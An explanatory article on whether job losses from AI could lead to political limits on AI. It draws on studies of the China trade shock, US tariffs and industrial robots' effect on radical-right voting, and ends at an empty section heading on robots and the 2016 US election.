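# Job losses from AI as a trigger for political limits on AI

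## How job losses could lead to limits on AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) may put many people out of work. Those people, and others who fear losing their jobs, may then press governments to restrict AI. Economists and political scientists have studied similar reactions to Chinese imports and industrial robots, and researchers have more recently begun to ask whether AI will provoke one too. A *political brake* is a law, rule, vote or binding agreement that slows the use or development of AI.

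In *The Coming AI Backlash*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US policy institute, McGuire expects AI policy to be the most important issue of the 2028 presidential election, partly because productivity figures will not console people who lose their livelihoods. McGuire concedes that AI played no part in the 2024 election.

Job losses could lead to limits that slow AI through a sequence of eight steps, though the sequence can stop at any step: (1) AI becomes able to do a task; (2) firms adopt it; (3) workers lose jobs or never get hired; (4) people blame AI; (5) the issue becomes more important in elections; (6) parties take it up; (7) a law passes and takes effect; and (8) AI slows as a result.

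### From a task to a lost job

*Exposure* is how strongly a technology could affect a worker, an occupation or a region, measured before the effect is known. *Displacement* is the actual loss of jobs or tasks, even if the worker soon finds other work. High exposure does not always lead to displacement. Germany's Institute for Employment Research rates how much of each occupation existing technology could do, and tax clerks score 100% because software can handle virtually all of their core tasks. But *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), a survey experiment on how employers plan for AI, warns against reading such a score as a prediction of job loss. Adoption also depends on regulation, on how firms reorganise and on demand for what they sell.

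A firm that adopts AI may keep its staff and produce more, or it may stop hiring. A hiring freeze draws less political attention than a plant closure because applicants who hear nothing back seldom learn why, and no town suddenly loses its main employer.

### Blame

*Attribution* is the cause people name for a job loss, correct or not, and it affects what they ask of government. Di Tella and Rodrik (2020), in *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, ran an online experiment with more than 6,000 Americans in 2018. Most participants read a mock news article about a garment factory that was about to close. The damage was the same in every version, but the cause varied: weak demand, labour-saving technology, bad management, or one of three kinds of move abroad. A control group read about changes at the factory that caused no job losses. The stories about moving abroad raised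 support for import barriers two to three times as much as those about technology or demand. Changing the destination from France to Cambodia raised support by six percentage points.

Voters seem to object less to losing jobs to machines than to foreign competitors. But participants in the experiment could choose only between doing nothing, paying the displaced workers and restricting imports. Limiting the technology was not an option, so the experiment did not measure how many would have wanted that.

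Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022), in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, gave about 3,100 people in Spain the option of slowing the adoption of technology at work. In the control group, fewer than 5% wanted to slow it and 66% wanted to speed it up. Support for slowing was 28 percentage points higher among the most worried than among the least worried, while support for unemployment benefits barely differed. Asking a random subset to think about technology at work also raised support for slowing it, which suggests that worry is one cause of that support. So some worried people do want to slow technology, though few respondents did in this survey, which predates ChatGPT. In the United States, Ladreit (2022), in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, found that a story about automation did not increase support for government intervention, and traced this to views of fairness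 and to how vulnerable people felt.

### Salience

People can blame AI for job losses and still vote on other issues. An issue's *salience* is how much weight voters give it relative to other issues when they vote, which is separate from their opinion of it. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Among those who had read no political message, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation, and 45% said they would sign a petition. Only about 3% of the full sample went on to sign one, although few causes would get most survey respondents to click through to a petition site.

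The researchers also showed some respondents invented political statements. A pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points. Optimistic and balanced statements reduced people's willingness to sign anything by about 3 points. A politician who raised the subject in 2024 could therefore change opinions without gaining activists, which gives parties a reason to avoid it.

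### Parties and laws

Parties also have to see something to gain. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, which draws on a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, argues that this depends on whom the public believes AI will help and hurt. Politicians may not share the public's view. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents. The politicians mostly thought AI would complement workers and favoured long-term policies, while the constituents were more likely to expect it to replace workers and preferred protection against short-term harm.

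Even a party that wants to limit AI needs a majority, a law that survives the courts and an agency to enforce it. Each takes time, and AI keeps changing during the *lag* between one step and the next. McGuire worries that delay lets pressure build until a crisis produces a hasty law that protects people badly and still damages the industry. A law can also take effect without slowing anything, because it covers too narrow a use or the work moves elsewhere.

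The steps need not come in this order. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, a study of speeches in 33 parliaments, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) argue that politicians can fight over a technology before its winners and losers are known. Expected job losses can then lead to limits, as actual losses can. American lawmakers and voters were already passing limits on AI when unemployment was 4.0%, lower than a year before.

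### Which responses slow AI

Governments can answer job losses in ways that leave AI untouched.

| Response | Example | Direct effect on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A duty to report layoffs in which AI played a part | None |
| Compensation | Unemployment benefits, retraining | None |
| Deployment limit | A ban on replacing a given kind of worker, a tax on robots | Slows its use |
| Development limit | A pause on training new models, a cap on data centres | Slows the building of more capable AI |

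Only limits on deployment or development would themselves slow AI, but disclosure and compensation can change how likely those limits are. Official counts of AI layoffs would let people identify AI as the cause of job losses. Generous compensation might reduce the pressure for limits, though the Spanish results make that doubtful. The workers most worried about technology wanted it slowed, but they didn't support benefits more than other workers did.

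Firms could keep replacing staff with existing AI models during a pause on training new ones. A ban on AI in one profession would protect workers in that profession but barely slow AI development, unless enough such bans cut the revenue that pays for new models.

Chueri and Törnberg classify the responses differently. Compensation absorbs losses, training helps workers adapt, enablement expands adoption through investment and infrastructure, and regulation and restriction govern the pace and terms of adoption. The last category ranges from giving workers a say in how employers use AI to moratoria, so a speech counted there may or may not call for slowing AI. A government worried about jobs may also choose enablement and push AI faster.

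### How researchers measure the effect of a shock

To test the chain on past cases, researchers need a number for how hard a shock hit each region. The best-known work concerns the *China trade shock*, the fast rise of Chinese imports from the 1990s, which the United States eventually answered with tariffs. It relies on a *shift-share measure*, which Park (2026), in *Shift-Share Designs in Political Science*, writes in this form:

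Xᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼDⱼ

Here Xᵢ is region i's exposure. The share wᵢⱼ is the fraction of the region's workers employed in industry j at the start, and the shift Dⱼ is the national change in that industry.

In an invented region, 40% of workers make furniture and 60% process food. Chinese imports' share of national demand rises by 20 percentage points in furniture and by 2 in food. The region's exposure is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 2 = 9.2. A second region, with 10% of workers in furniture and 90% in food, has an exposure of 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8. A researcher can check whether votes shifted more in the first region than in the second.

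That comparison can mislead because American furniture makers may have been failing anyway, with shops buying Chinese goods to fill the gap. The imports would then be partly a result of the decline, and the voters' anger would have a domestic cause. To separate cause from correlation, researchers use an *instrumental variable*, which is an outside source of variation. For the trade shock, they use Chinese exports to other rich countries, which American firms' troubles should hardly affect. If those exports rose by 15 points in furniture and 2 in food, the first region scores 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 2 = 7.2 on the instrument and the second scores 3.3.

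The estimate uses only the part of measured exposure that moves with these scores. Suppose that, across many regions, each additional point on the instrument goes with 1.4 more points of exposure and 0.7 more points of vote share for a protectionist party. The estimated effect is then 0.7 ÷ 1.4, or half a point of vote share per point of exposure.

Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2018), in *Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs*, show that such an estimate is sound if the industry shocks are as good as random and there are many of them, each with a small weight, so that chance differences cancel out. Two industries would be too few in practice. Other researchers instead assume that a region's mix of industries is unrelated to other causes of the outcome. That assumption is hard to defend for the trade shock, because automation may have affected regions through the same industries.

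These conditions affect the results. When Park reran Colantone and Stanig's well-known European study of Chinese imports and elections using what Park considered the correct procedure, the findings were no longer statistically significant. Park died before finishing the manuscript, so the correction should also be checked. Shift-share studies also compare regions, so they can show that harder-hit places moved further towards a party, but they reveal little about how far the whole country moved. For AI, a researcher could do the same calculation with occupations in place of industries.

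### An early version of the argument

Around January 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a post on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, argued that job protection would hold AI back. *Protectionism will Slow the Deployment of AI* starts from who would feel threatened. Language models do the work of writers, lawyers and doctors, and anyone can try being replaced at home. These professionals are also close to power, because legislators, civil servants, donors and journalists mostly come from the same class. The post lists measures they might win:

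- bans on AI in certain professions, and more occupational licensing
- restrictions in the name of protecting children
- liability for the makers of models
- licences for AI development, which would favour large companies that agree to stay out of some uses

It expects these rules to be badly designed from a safety point of view and to slow both deployment and research all the same.

The post's prediction about who would worry has held up. In *What is Work For?* (2026), 40% of white-collar workers thought it at least somewhat likely that AI or automation would replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. In the earlier Spanish survey, less skilled people were more pessimistic. The surveys asked different questions in different places, so they are at best weak evidence of a reversal.

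One commenter replied that AI would benefit nearly everyone, including people whose jobs it threatens, so no coalition would form against it. The commenter also expected fear of falling behind China and the political power of large technology companies to prevent limits. The main dispute was whether slowing AI requires new federal law. If it does, the commenter argued, the industry needs only one ally among the House, the Senate, the presidency, the courts and the bureaucracy to block it. The post's author thought agencies could stretch their existing powers, as one did when it halted evictions during the Covid pandemic.

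According to the post, people may also push for limits on AI without ever citing job loss. Professionals who want protection can talk about patients' safety or children instead. This makes it harder to tell whether job losses led to a given law. A law justified on safety grounds may have won its majority through the support of people protecting their jobs, but it is just as easy to attribute a law to job fears when it passed because of safety concerns.

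### Why forecasters of AI care

Many forecasts of AI progress assume that nothing interrupts it. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, another forum post, objects that they leave out a war over Taiwan, which would cut the supply of advanced chips. When it was written, a prediction market put the chance of an invasion before 2030 at about 37%. AI could influence such a war, but the war could also start for unrelated reasons, so a forecaster can roughly treat it as a random interruption with a fixed chance each year. At 5% a year, the chance of at least one interruption is about 40% over ten years and 19% over four. The faster AI progresses, the less likely it is to be interrupted before it reaches a given level of capability.

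Political limits on AI that are triggered by job losses become more likely as AI displaces more workers. If the risk of limits depends on how many million jobs are lost, rather than how many years pass, then squeezing the same losses into four years leaves the total risk unchanged. It may even increase the risk if sudden losses anger people more. But faster AI also gives legislatures less time to act, which reduces the risk.

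Political limits on AI are most likely in the futures where AI spreads fastest. If the limits slow that spread in time, a forecast that omits them will overestimate how likely those futures are. A limit that saves jobs also reduces the job losses that led to it, so the pressure to keep it may fade while AI continues to improve.

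## The China trade shock: from lost factory jobs to tariffs

Economists have studied the China trade shock from the first lost jobs through the legal limits that followed and their aftermath, which makes it the best-documented test of how job losses lead to political limits. Americans lost factory jobs to Chinese imports, and voters and legislators in the hardest-hit places reacted. The US government began to impose steep tariffs in 2018, 16 years after China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) and long after the fastest growth in imports had ended.

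### How many jobs, and where

The shock began after Congress voted in October 2000 to make low tariffs on Chinese goods permanent. US law contained two sets of tariffs, as Che, Lu and colleagues explain in *Did Trade Liberalization with China Influence US Elections?* (2021). Goods from WTO members faced rates averaging 4%, while goods from countries such as China faced rates from 1930 that averaged 34%. From 1980 presidents gave China the lower rates one year at a time, and Congress could refuse. Renewal became a regular fight after the Chinese government crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989, so any firm that invested in Chinese supply risked a sudden tariff increase. The new law removed that risk, without lowering the tariffs already in place, when China joined the WTO in December 2001. Imports from China surged, and its share of US imports rose from 3% in 1990 to 17% in 2007.

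US factory employment fell by 19% between October 2000 and March 2007, and Chinese imports were only one cause. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*, an essay from the US research organisation Equitable Growth, attributes the loss of 1.5 to 2 million jobs between 2000 and 2007 to these imports. It also attributes about a quarter of the fall in factory jobs to them, but the two estimates are inconsistent, since a quarter of a 19% fall would be roughly 800,000 jobs. Even 2 million jobs would be only about 1.5% of the roughly 132 million US payroll jobs in 2000.

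The losses were so visible because they were concentrated in places that made textiles, furniture and home electronics. By 2019, places where the shock was one standard deviation larger had lost additional factory jobs equal to 1.4% of their original working-age population, or about one manufacturing worker in seven. More than a third of US manufacturing workers faced a shock at least that large. The jobs also paid well for people without a degree. In manufacturing, 43% of these workers were in the top third of earners nationally, compared with 23% in other industries.

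Most workers stayed in manufacturing until they retired, though economists had expected them to move away or change industry. Their earnings grew more slowly, and they became less likely to leave town. Total employment in the exposed places had recovered by 2013, but the new jobs were mostly in low-paid services and went mainly to younger people, women and immigrants. The number of local jobs therefore didn't reflect the continuing harm to manufacturing workers. Three years later, voters in these places helped elect a president who promised tariffs.

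### What Congress expected in 2000

Members of Congress who voted for trade with China may not have known how it would affect their districts, or they may have known and accepted it. It is hard to tell which, because a member could cast the same vote in either case. Bombardini, Li and Trebbi (2023), in *Did US Politicians Expect the China Shock?*, used the House's repeated votes on China's trade status between 1990 and 2001 to distinguish the two explanations. They assume that members knew certain facts and test whether the votes are consistent with that assumption, so they don't need to know everything a member knew.

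The votes were consistent with members having enough information to predict at least 55% of the variation in the coming shock. In some years the researchers could not rule out perfect foresight over the next five years. This does not prove that members foresaw the shock, and their foresight seems to have been worst around 2000, when it mattered most. Bombardini, Li and Trebbi (2021), in an earlier draft, rejected perfect foresight for that period, when China was entering new industries. Members still had some information about the likely losses. Representative Bill Pascrell of New Jersey, citing the International Trade Commission, told the House during the 2000 debate that the country would lose a net 872,000 jobs over ten years.

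Bombardini and colleagues conclude that members expected these losses but "did not give it substantial weight." A member whose district was at the 75th percentile of exposure was 3 to 5 percentage points less likely to vote for normal trade than one whose district was at the 25th. The same difference in percentile on the ideological scale changed the likelihood by 13 to 17 points. Local losses mattered more to Democrats and to members who had won narrowly. In the researchers' simulations, perfect information barely changed overall support for trade with China, but giving more weight to local losses reversed the House's vote.

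Good forecasts of job losses from AI may therefore do little by themselves to make legislators act.

### Legislators changed their votes and kept their seats

*How legislators respond to localized economic shocks* (Feigenbaum and Hall, 2015) examined House votes and elections from 1990 to 2010. It found that larger shocks to their districts from Chinese imports led members to vote in a more protectionist direction on trade bills but did not change their votes on other bills. The shift on trade was largest where incumbents were in most danger of losing. Incumbents in exposed districts won re-election as often as others and were no more likely to face a challenger from their own party, and their districts were no more likely to change parties.

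Feigenbaum and Hall conclude that incumbents protected themselves by taking the position their voters wanted. A researcher who looked only for defeated politicians would have found no reaction. If AI eliminates jobs, the first political sign may likewise be that sitting legislators change their votes on AI bills, even if none of them loses an election.

According to *From Tiananmen to outsourcing*, a study of congressional voting on China, some legislators from hard-hit districts took positions hostile to the country on issues beyond trade. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that votes on other bills stayed the same, because a change on a handful of China bills could be too small to show up in an average across all House votes.

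But members of Congress risk little by casting a protectionist vote they expect to lose. Protectionist members could satisfy their districts year after year without blocking any imports, and the average US tariff on Chinese goods was still only 3.1% at the start of 2018. By easing local anger, such votes may even have delayed the point when someone had to act on it.

### The Republican gains after 2010

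The effect on elections came later. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, studied television audiences, campaign donations and election results between 2000 and 2016. They calculated import exposure for commuting zones (groups of counties that share a labour market) with a shift-share measure like the one described earlier, based on local job shares in 2000. Their instrument combined Chinese exports to eight other rich countries with job shares from ten years earlier.

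Congressional districts cut across commuting zones, so the researchers split the mainland United States into 3,772 pieces, each the overlap of one county with one district. They gave each piece the trade exposure of its commuting zone and weighted it by its share of the district's voting-age population. Nearly all districts were redrawn in 2012, and redrawn districts switch parties far more often for reasons unrelated to trade, so the researchers left out the change between the 2010 and 2012 elections for those districts.

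They also controlled for manufacturing's share of local employment, so the comparison is mostly between places that had similar amounts of industry but made different products. For example, one place might have made furniture and the other a product that China hardly exported.

The results below compare a place at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th. For House elections, that gap is 0.49 percentage points of import penetration, which is the rise in Chinese imports as a share of the initial US market. Each extra point of penetration raised the chance of a Republican win by 24.08 percentage points, so the effect in the table is 24.08 × 0.49 = 11.8. The t-value is the estimate divided by its standard error, and researchers usually want it to be at least about 2.

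| Outcome | Period | Effect of higher exposure (percentage points) | t-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnout in House elections | 2002–2010 | +2.6 | 2.7 |
| Republican share of the House vote | 2002–2010 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Chance that a Republican wins the House seat | 2002–2010 | +11.8 | 2.0 |
| Chance that a conservative Republican wins it | 2002–2016 | +13.2 | 1.7 |
| Republican share of the presidential vote | 2000–2008 | +0.9 | 1.9 |
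| Republican share of the presidential vote | 2000–2016 | +1.0 | 1.9 |

Republicans won more seats without winning more votes, probably because of where the votes moved. They seem to have gained votes in competitive districts, where a few points decide the seat, and lost votes in districts they held safely, though neither estimate is precise. The effect on which party won first appeared in the 2010 midterm elections, which brought many members of the Tea Party, an insurgent conservative movement, into Congress. It lasted through 2016.

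Moderate candidates lost the most. By 2016, the fall in moderate Democrats' chances of winning was 86% as large as the rise in conservative Republicans' chances. Between 2002 and 2010, donations from the most liberal third of donors grew about 35% more in exposed districts than in less exposed ones, and donations from the most conservative third grew about 23% more. Donations from the middle third showed no clear difference. Fox News, a conservative channel, gained about 5 percentage points more audience share in exposed places between 2004 and 2012.

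The direction of the shift depended on a county's racial and ethnic makeup. In counties where most voting-age residents were non-Hispanic White, exposure helped conservative Republicans. In the other counties, it raised a liberal Democrat's chance of winning by 21.5 percentage points (t = 2.7), with almost all of that gain coming from moderate Democrats. White-majority districts made up 370 of the 432 in the study, so Republicans gained seats overall. Autor and colleagues warn that splitting the data this way makes false positives more likely.

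The paper offers two explanations for why the same economic loss pushed voters towards opposite parties. Lost jobs reduce local tax revenue and increase the need for public money, so groups may compete for what is left by backing the party they trust. Hardship may also strengthen people's attachment to their own group, which politicians can exploit.

The researchers call their evidence "strong though not definitive", which seems right. Several of the main results fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the results for viewers, donors and elections point in the same direction.

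Republicans also gained from anger about trade, even though theirs was a free-trade party. Autor and colleagues note that support for protection in exposed districts did not depend on party. Imports had raised support for protectionist bills equally among members of Congress from safe Democratic and safe Republican seats, and about twice as much among members from competitive seats. Voters in an exposed district could therefore replace a Democrat with a Republican and still have a protectionist in Congress.

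They suspect that trade had a strong political effect because its damage was concentrated. Chinese imports hurt an identifiable set of places and people, while new technology had affected professionals in rich cities as well as workers in factory towns. Industrial robots were more like trade, because they replaced workers in particular factory regions. If AI mainly displaces office workers spread across many cities, the same number of lost jobs may produce a weaker reaction.

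### Evidence that Democrats gained first

Che and colleagues reached a different result for the first decade. They measured exposure by the threat of higher tariffs that Congress removed in 2000. For each industry, they subtracted the normal tariff from the higher rate that Chinese goods would have faced if a renewal had failed. The higher rate averaged 34% and the normal rate 4%, a gap of 30 percentage points. A county was more exposed if more of its workers were in industries with large gaps. They then compared how votes changed after 2000, relative to the 1990s, in more and less exposed counties.

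Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure to the China trade shock raised the Democratic share of the House vote by 2.2 points in the 2000s. The gain peaked in 2008 and was gone by 2016.

To explain this, they compared Democrats and Republicans who had barely won their House seats, since their districts were likely to be similar. In the early 2000s the Democrats were clearly more likely to vote to restrict trade. Between 2012 and 2016 the Republicans voted much like them, or were even more opposed to trade. On this account, voters in exposed places moved towards whichever party seemed more likely to protect them, and moved back once Republicans had changed their position. This is plausible, but it does not explain why White-majority areas and other areas moved in opposite directions.

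Much of the disagreement about House elections comes from the studies' different starting years. Autor and colleagues began in 2002, when Democrats may already have made some of their gains, while Che and colleagues began in 1992. Both find a movement towards Republicans after 2008. Other differences remain, since Che and colleagues found no effect on turnout or on presidential votes in the first decade. Jones, Menendez and Owen (2026) give a general reason for caution. A single estimate for a region adds up political effects that can cancel out, so a small net effect may result from large movements in both directions.

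Democrats opposed imports earlier, but a Republican president imposed the tariffs. Similarly, the party that benefits at first from job losses caused by AI may not be the one that limits AI.

### Europe: Brexit and nationalist parties

Europe also imported more from China, and voting there followed a similar pattern. Colantone and Stanig found that British regions more exposed to Chinese imports voted more strongly to leave the European Union in 2016. In a study of western Europe, they also linked import exposure to support for nationalist and far-right parties. That second result lost its statistical significance in Park's unfinished reanalysis. However, Autor and colleagues cite separate studies of France and Germany in which regions more exposed to trade with low-wage countries moved further towards the far right. Those researchers also compared regions by exposure, so their results may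 have some of the same problems.

Voters in the British regions that had lost factories supported leaving the European Union, which did nothing to keep out Chinese goods. People who lose work to AI could likewise vote for parties that mainly promise changes to immigration or trade, and the use of AI would continue as before.

### Why Trade Adjustment Assistance did not prevent the reaction

Congress had already created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 to provide retraining and income support to people who lost work to imports. If such compensation reliably prevented political limits, places exposed to import competition should have had less reason to want tariffs.

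One problem was that workers had to petition for help and show, under complicated rules, that they had lost their jobs because of trade. Workers were less likely to apply for help or receive it in districts whose members of Congress criticised the programme. Many relied on disability payments or early retirement instead.

The programme also missed most of the damage. Equitable Growth attributes 56% of the long-run fall in factory jobs in places exposed to Chinese imports to fewer young people starting work in factories. People who were never hired could not claim for a layoff. Retraining individuals also did not make up for a town's falling house prices and tax revenue. If AI leads employers to mostly stop hiring beginners, a programme for laid-off workers would again leave out many of the people affected.

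There is some evidence that compensation helped where it reached people. In a 2011 study using the programme's records, Margalit found that voters reacted more strongly to jobs lost to foreign competition than to other job losses. But between 2000 and 2004, the president lost fewer votes over trade-related layoffs in places where the government had approved more of the affected workers for help. The programme was small and hard to use, and it failed to prevent tariffs, but a more generous one might have done more.

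Money may also not have been what some voters wanted. In Di Tella and Rodrik's experiment, support for import barriers rose far more when a factory moved abroad than when the same jobs were lost to technology. People who think a foreign competitor has wronged them may want the government to stop that competitor, which a retraining grant does not do.

### Sixteen years from shock to tariff

| Date | Event | Years since China joined the WTO |
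|---|---|---|
| October 2000 | Congress makes China's low tariffs permanent | −1 |
| December 2001 | China joins the WTO | 0 |
| March 2007 | US factory employment is 19% below its October 2000 level | 5 |
| November 2010 | Exposed districts begin to elect more Republicans | 9 |
| November 2016 | Donald Trump, who had called for a 45% tariff on Chinese goods, wins the presidency | 15 |
| February 2018 | The first tariff increases take effect | 16 |
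| December 2019 | The United States and China announce a truce, with the average US tariff on Chinese goods at 21% | 18 |
| 2025 | Trump returns to office and raises tariffs again | 23 |

The tariffs came about 11 years after 2007, by which time most of the jobs attributed to the shock had been lost, and a little over seven years after the election in which exposed districts began to turn Republican. Legislators' votes on trade bills had started to change well before that election.

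For much of this period, neither major party would reliably restrict trade. In the 2000s, House Democratic leaders joined Republicans in supporting new trade agreements, though many rank-and-file Democrats voted against them. More Republicans turned against such agreements after the financial crisis, and by 2016 the presidential candidates of both parties opposed new ones. The public as a whole never turned against globalisation, but a minority of voters who lived where their votes mattered most was enough to change the parties' positions.

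Luck also affected the timing of the tariffs, because the 2016 election was close. In a note related to their election study, Autor and colleagues calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan, and the presidency, if the trade shock had been half as large. The calculation assumes that imports affected the result only by shifting each county's vote, so it leaves out their earlier influence on Congress and the parties. Had Clinton won, the tariffs might have come later or never. Trump did not need a new law to impose them, because Congress had long ago given presidents wide powers over tariffs.

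The 2018 tariffs came too late to prevent most of the job losses. China's manufacturing exports grew 11.5 percentage points a year faster than the world's between 2000 and 2010, but only 2.8 points faster between 2010 and 2016. The closed factories had not reopened, and many of their former workers were near retirement.

### The tariffs won votes without restoring jobs

Between 2018 and 2019 the United States raised its average tariff on Chinese goods from 3.1% to 21.0%, and China raised its average tariff on American goods from 8.0% to 21.8%. *Help for the Heartland?* (Autor, Beck and colleagues, 2026) tracks monthly employment in 722 commuting zones through 2023. It compares places whose industries gained protection with those whose industries did not, and separately measures exposure to foreign retaliation.

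The tariffs did not bring back jobs. The researchers' estimates imply that, in a place with average exposure, US tariffs raised the share of the population in work by 0.05 percentage points through 2019, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Other countries' retaliation lowered it by 0.07 points, though that harm faded by 2023. The government paid farmers more than $23 billion to make up for lost exports, but this offset only a small part of the job losses from retaliation. Five years after the tariffs began, places whose industries they protected still had no clear gain in employment. Factories did not add jobs either, and those that bought many inputs covered by the tariffs may have lost some.

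Firms might have needed more than five years to respond, but that is a long time for workers to wait for factory jobs. Firms might also have doubted in 2018 that the tariffs would last, but Joe Biden kept them largely unchanged.

Republicans still benefited from the tariffs. In surveys, people in protected places supported tariffs more strongly and became more likely to identify as Republicans. Compared with 2016, these places also moved towards Trump in 2020 and 2024. Retaliation by other countries did little to reduce these gains. It fell largely on Republican strongholds, whereas many protected places were in swing states. In an earlier version of the study, Autor, Beck and colleagues (2024) also found that protected places became more likely to elect Republicans to Congress. But other researchers found that retaliation cost Republicans seats in the 2018 midterm elections.

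People in places protected by the tariffs did not report larger increases in income than people elsewhere, so they do not seem to have imagined an economic benefit. The Republican gains were largest where Chinese imports had done the most damage in the 2000s, even though employment there did no better than elsewhere. Autor and colleagues think these voters rewarded Trump for confronting China and taking their side. They infer this mainly by ruling out alternatives, but their explanation fits the evidence better than any economic one.

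A party could therefore gain from limiting AI even if the limits saved few jobs, and it would have little reason to drop them if employment didn't recover. The comparison is weakest on who gets the blame. Trump could present tariffs as a defence against a foreign rival, but most of the leading AI companies are American, and voters may not reward a party in the same way for fighting them.

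## Industrial robots and radical-right voting in Western Europe

Industrial robots and Chinese imports displaced factory workers in roughly the same decades. In Western Europe, the people most exposed to robots became more likely to vote for the nationalist, anti-immigration parties of the radical right. The United States eventually imposed steep tariffs on Chinese imports, but governments put hardly any limits on robots.

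An industrial robot works without a human operator, and a firm can adapt it to several tasks, such as welding or packing. *Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) puts the US stock at about 1.7 robots per thousand workers in 2015. Each robot can replace several people, and *We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) cites an American estimate that one more robot in a local labour market reduces employment there by about six workers. In Germany, new jobs in business services made up for the factory jobs that robots eliminated, but young people found fewer openings in manufacturing.

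### Why the researchers moved from regions to individuals

The 2019 paper first compared regions, covering 83 elections in 14 countries between 1993 and 2016. It used a shift-share measure like the one for Chinese imports, with the growth in robots per worker in each industry as the shift. Firms buy more robots in good times, when voters may also be happier with mainstream parties, so a simple comparison could hide some of the effect. The paper therefore used the growth of robots in the same industries in other European countries as an instrument, which roughly doubled the estimate. A region one standard deviation more exposed to robots gave radical-right parties 1.8 percentage points more of the vote, compared with an average share of 5.7%.

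But regions are a crude unit for studying the effects of robots. A robot may raise the pay of the engineer who programs it and displace the welder who worked beside it, and both vote in the same region. Colantone told Bocconi University, where the three researchers work, that import competition had brought down entire industrial districts, whereas the firms that adopt robots tend to be successful. A region full of robots can therefore be doing well on average while many of its residents are not. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) report that regional data masked patterns of economic distress and political dissatisfaction that were clear in individual data.

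A person's current job is also a poor guide to whether robots have harmed them. A car worker displaced by a robot might find temporary work cleaning a fast-food restaurant. Cleaning is hard to automate, so a measure based on current occupation would count this person as safe. It would also miss the harm to anyone still unemployed and to young people who would once have gone to work in the car factory.

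### How they predicted each person's vulnerability

The researchers instead estimated what job each person would probably have had before the robots arrived. The 2019 paper sets out the calculation, which in simplified notation is:

Eᵢ = ΔR × Σⱼ pᵢⱼθⱼ

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability that someone of person i's age, gender, education and region would have worked in occupation j in the early 1990s, according to labour-force surveys from that time. The score θⱼ measures how easily a machine could do the work in that occupation. ΔR is the percentage growth in the country's stock of robots over the two years before the election.

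A hypothetical man left school at 18 and lives in a region that makes cars. Based on the old employment patterns, he has a 60% chance of being a machine operator, with a score of 0.9, and a 40% chance of being a care worker, with a score of 0.2. His vulnerability is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. A woman with a degree in the same region has a 10% chance of being a machine operator and a 90% chance of being a teacher, with a score of 0.1, so her vulnerability is 0.18. If the country's robot stock grew by 20%, their exposures are 0.124 and 0.036. The man's exposure is the same even if he now cleans restaurants or has no job.

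To build its instrument, the 2019 paper replaced each country's own robot growth with the average growth in other European countries. Politics in Lombardy, for example, should hardly affect how fast German or Swedish firms install robots. The results also held when the instrument used robot adoption in North America.

### The size of the effect

The 2021 study covers 13 countries and elections between 1999 and 2015. People at the 75th percentile of exposure to robots were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th, according to Bocconi University. Average support for these parties in the sample was only about 5%. The gap between the most and least exposed people in a region varied with how unequal exposure was there. It was a little over 3 points in Lombardy in 2006 and up to 6.5 points in the North region of France in 2002.

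People more exposed to robots were also less likely to have a permanent contract and less satisfied with their government and with democracy. Some of them moved left, but PRI's *Italian job part II* (2022) reports that the effect on support for the radical left was about a third as strong as for the radical right.

The main reason for doubt is that the measure depends heavily on education, age and gender. Less educated men may favour the radical right for cultural reasons unrelated to robots. The 2021 result holds after controls for hostility to immigrants, traditional values, fear of losing status, and globalisation. In the 2019 paper, adding controls for occupational class and basic values reduced the effect by about a quarter. This was a demanding test, since losing work may change people's values.

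The estimated effect also depends on how automation exposure is scored. In the 2019 paper, one standard deviation more exposure raised radical-right voting by 2.8 points when the score came from a widely used expert estimate of which jobs computers could take over, but by 1.3 points when it came from what workers themselves expected technology to do to jobs. The direction of the effect therefore looks fairly secure, but its size is uncertain by a factor of two. Like the trade studies, this one can't show how much of the radical right's overall growth came from robots.

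Later studies have mostly found an effect in the same direction. Brookings' *Does automation increase support for the far right* lists three further studies that found automation increased voting for the populist right.

### Why the radical right gained more than the left

Anelli and colleagues found in 2019 that exposure to industrial robots reduced support for the mainstream left, even though people who lose work to machines might be expected to vote for parties that promise higher benefits. They suggest that promises to compensate people harmed by automation had become less believable after the financial crisis squeezed public budgets, and that mainstream parties of left and right had come to offer similar welfare policies. The radical right promised, in general terms, to protect people and to return to how things used to be.

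Robots may also have weakened the unions that would have opposed them. Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues (2025), in *Robots Replacing Trade Unions*, estimated union membership by region and industry in 15 Western European countries between 2002 and 2018. In a region one standard deviation more exposed to robots, the unionisation rate fell by about a third of a standard deviation. The rate fell because jobs moved from the industries that adopted robots, which had strong unions, to industries with weaker unions. Membership did not clearly fall within the adopting industries. Unions can bargain over how a firm introduces a machine, and they have traditionally tied factory workers to left-wing parties. Workers displaced from unionised industries lost much of that influence.

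### Robots and the 2016 US election

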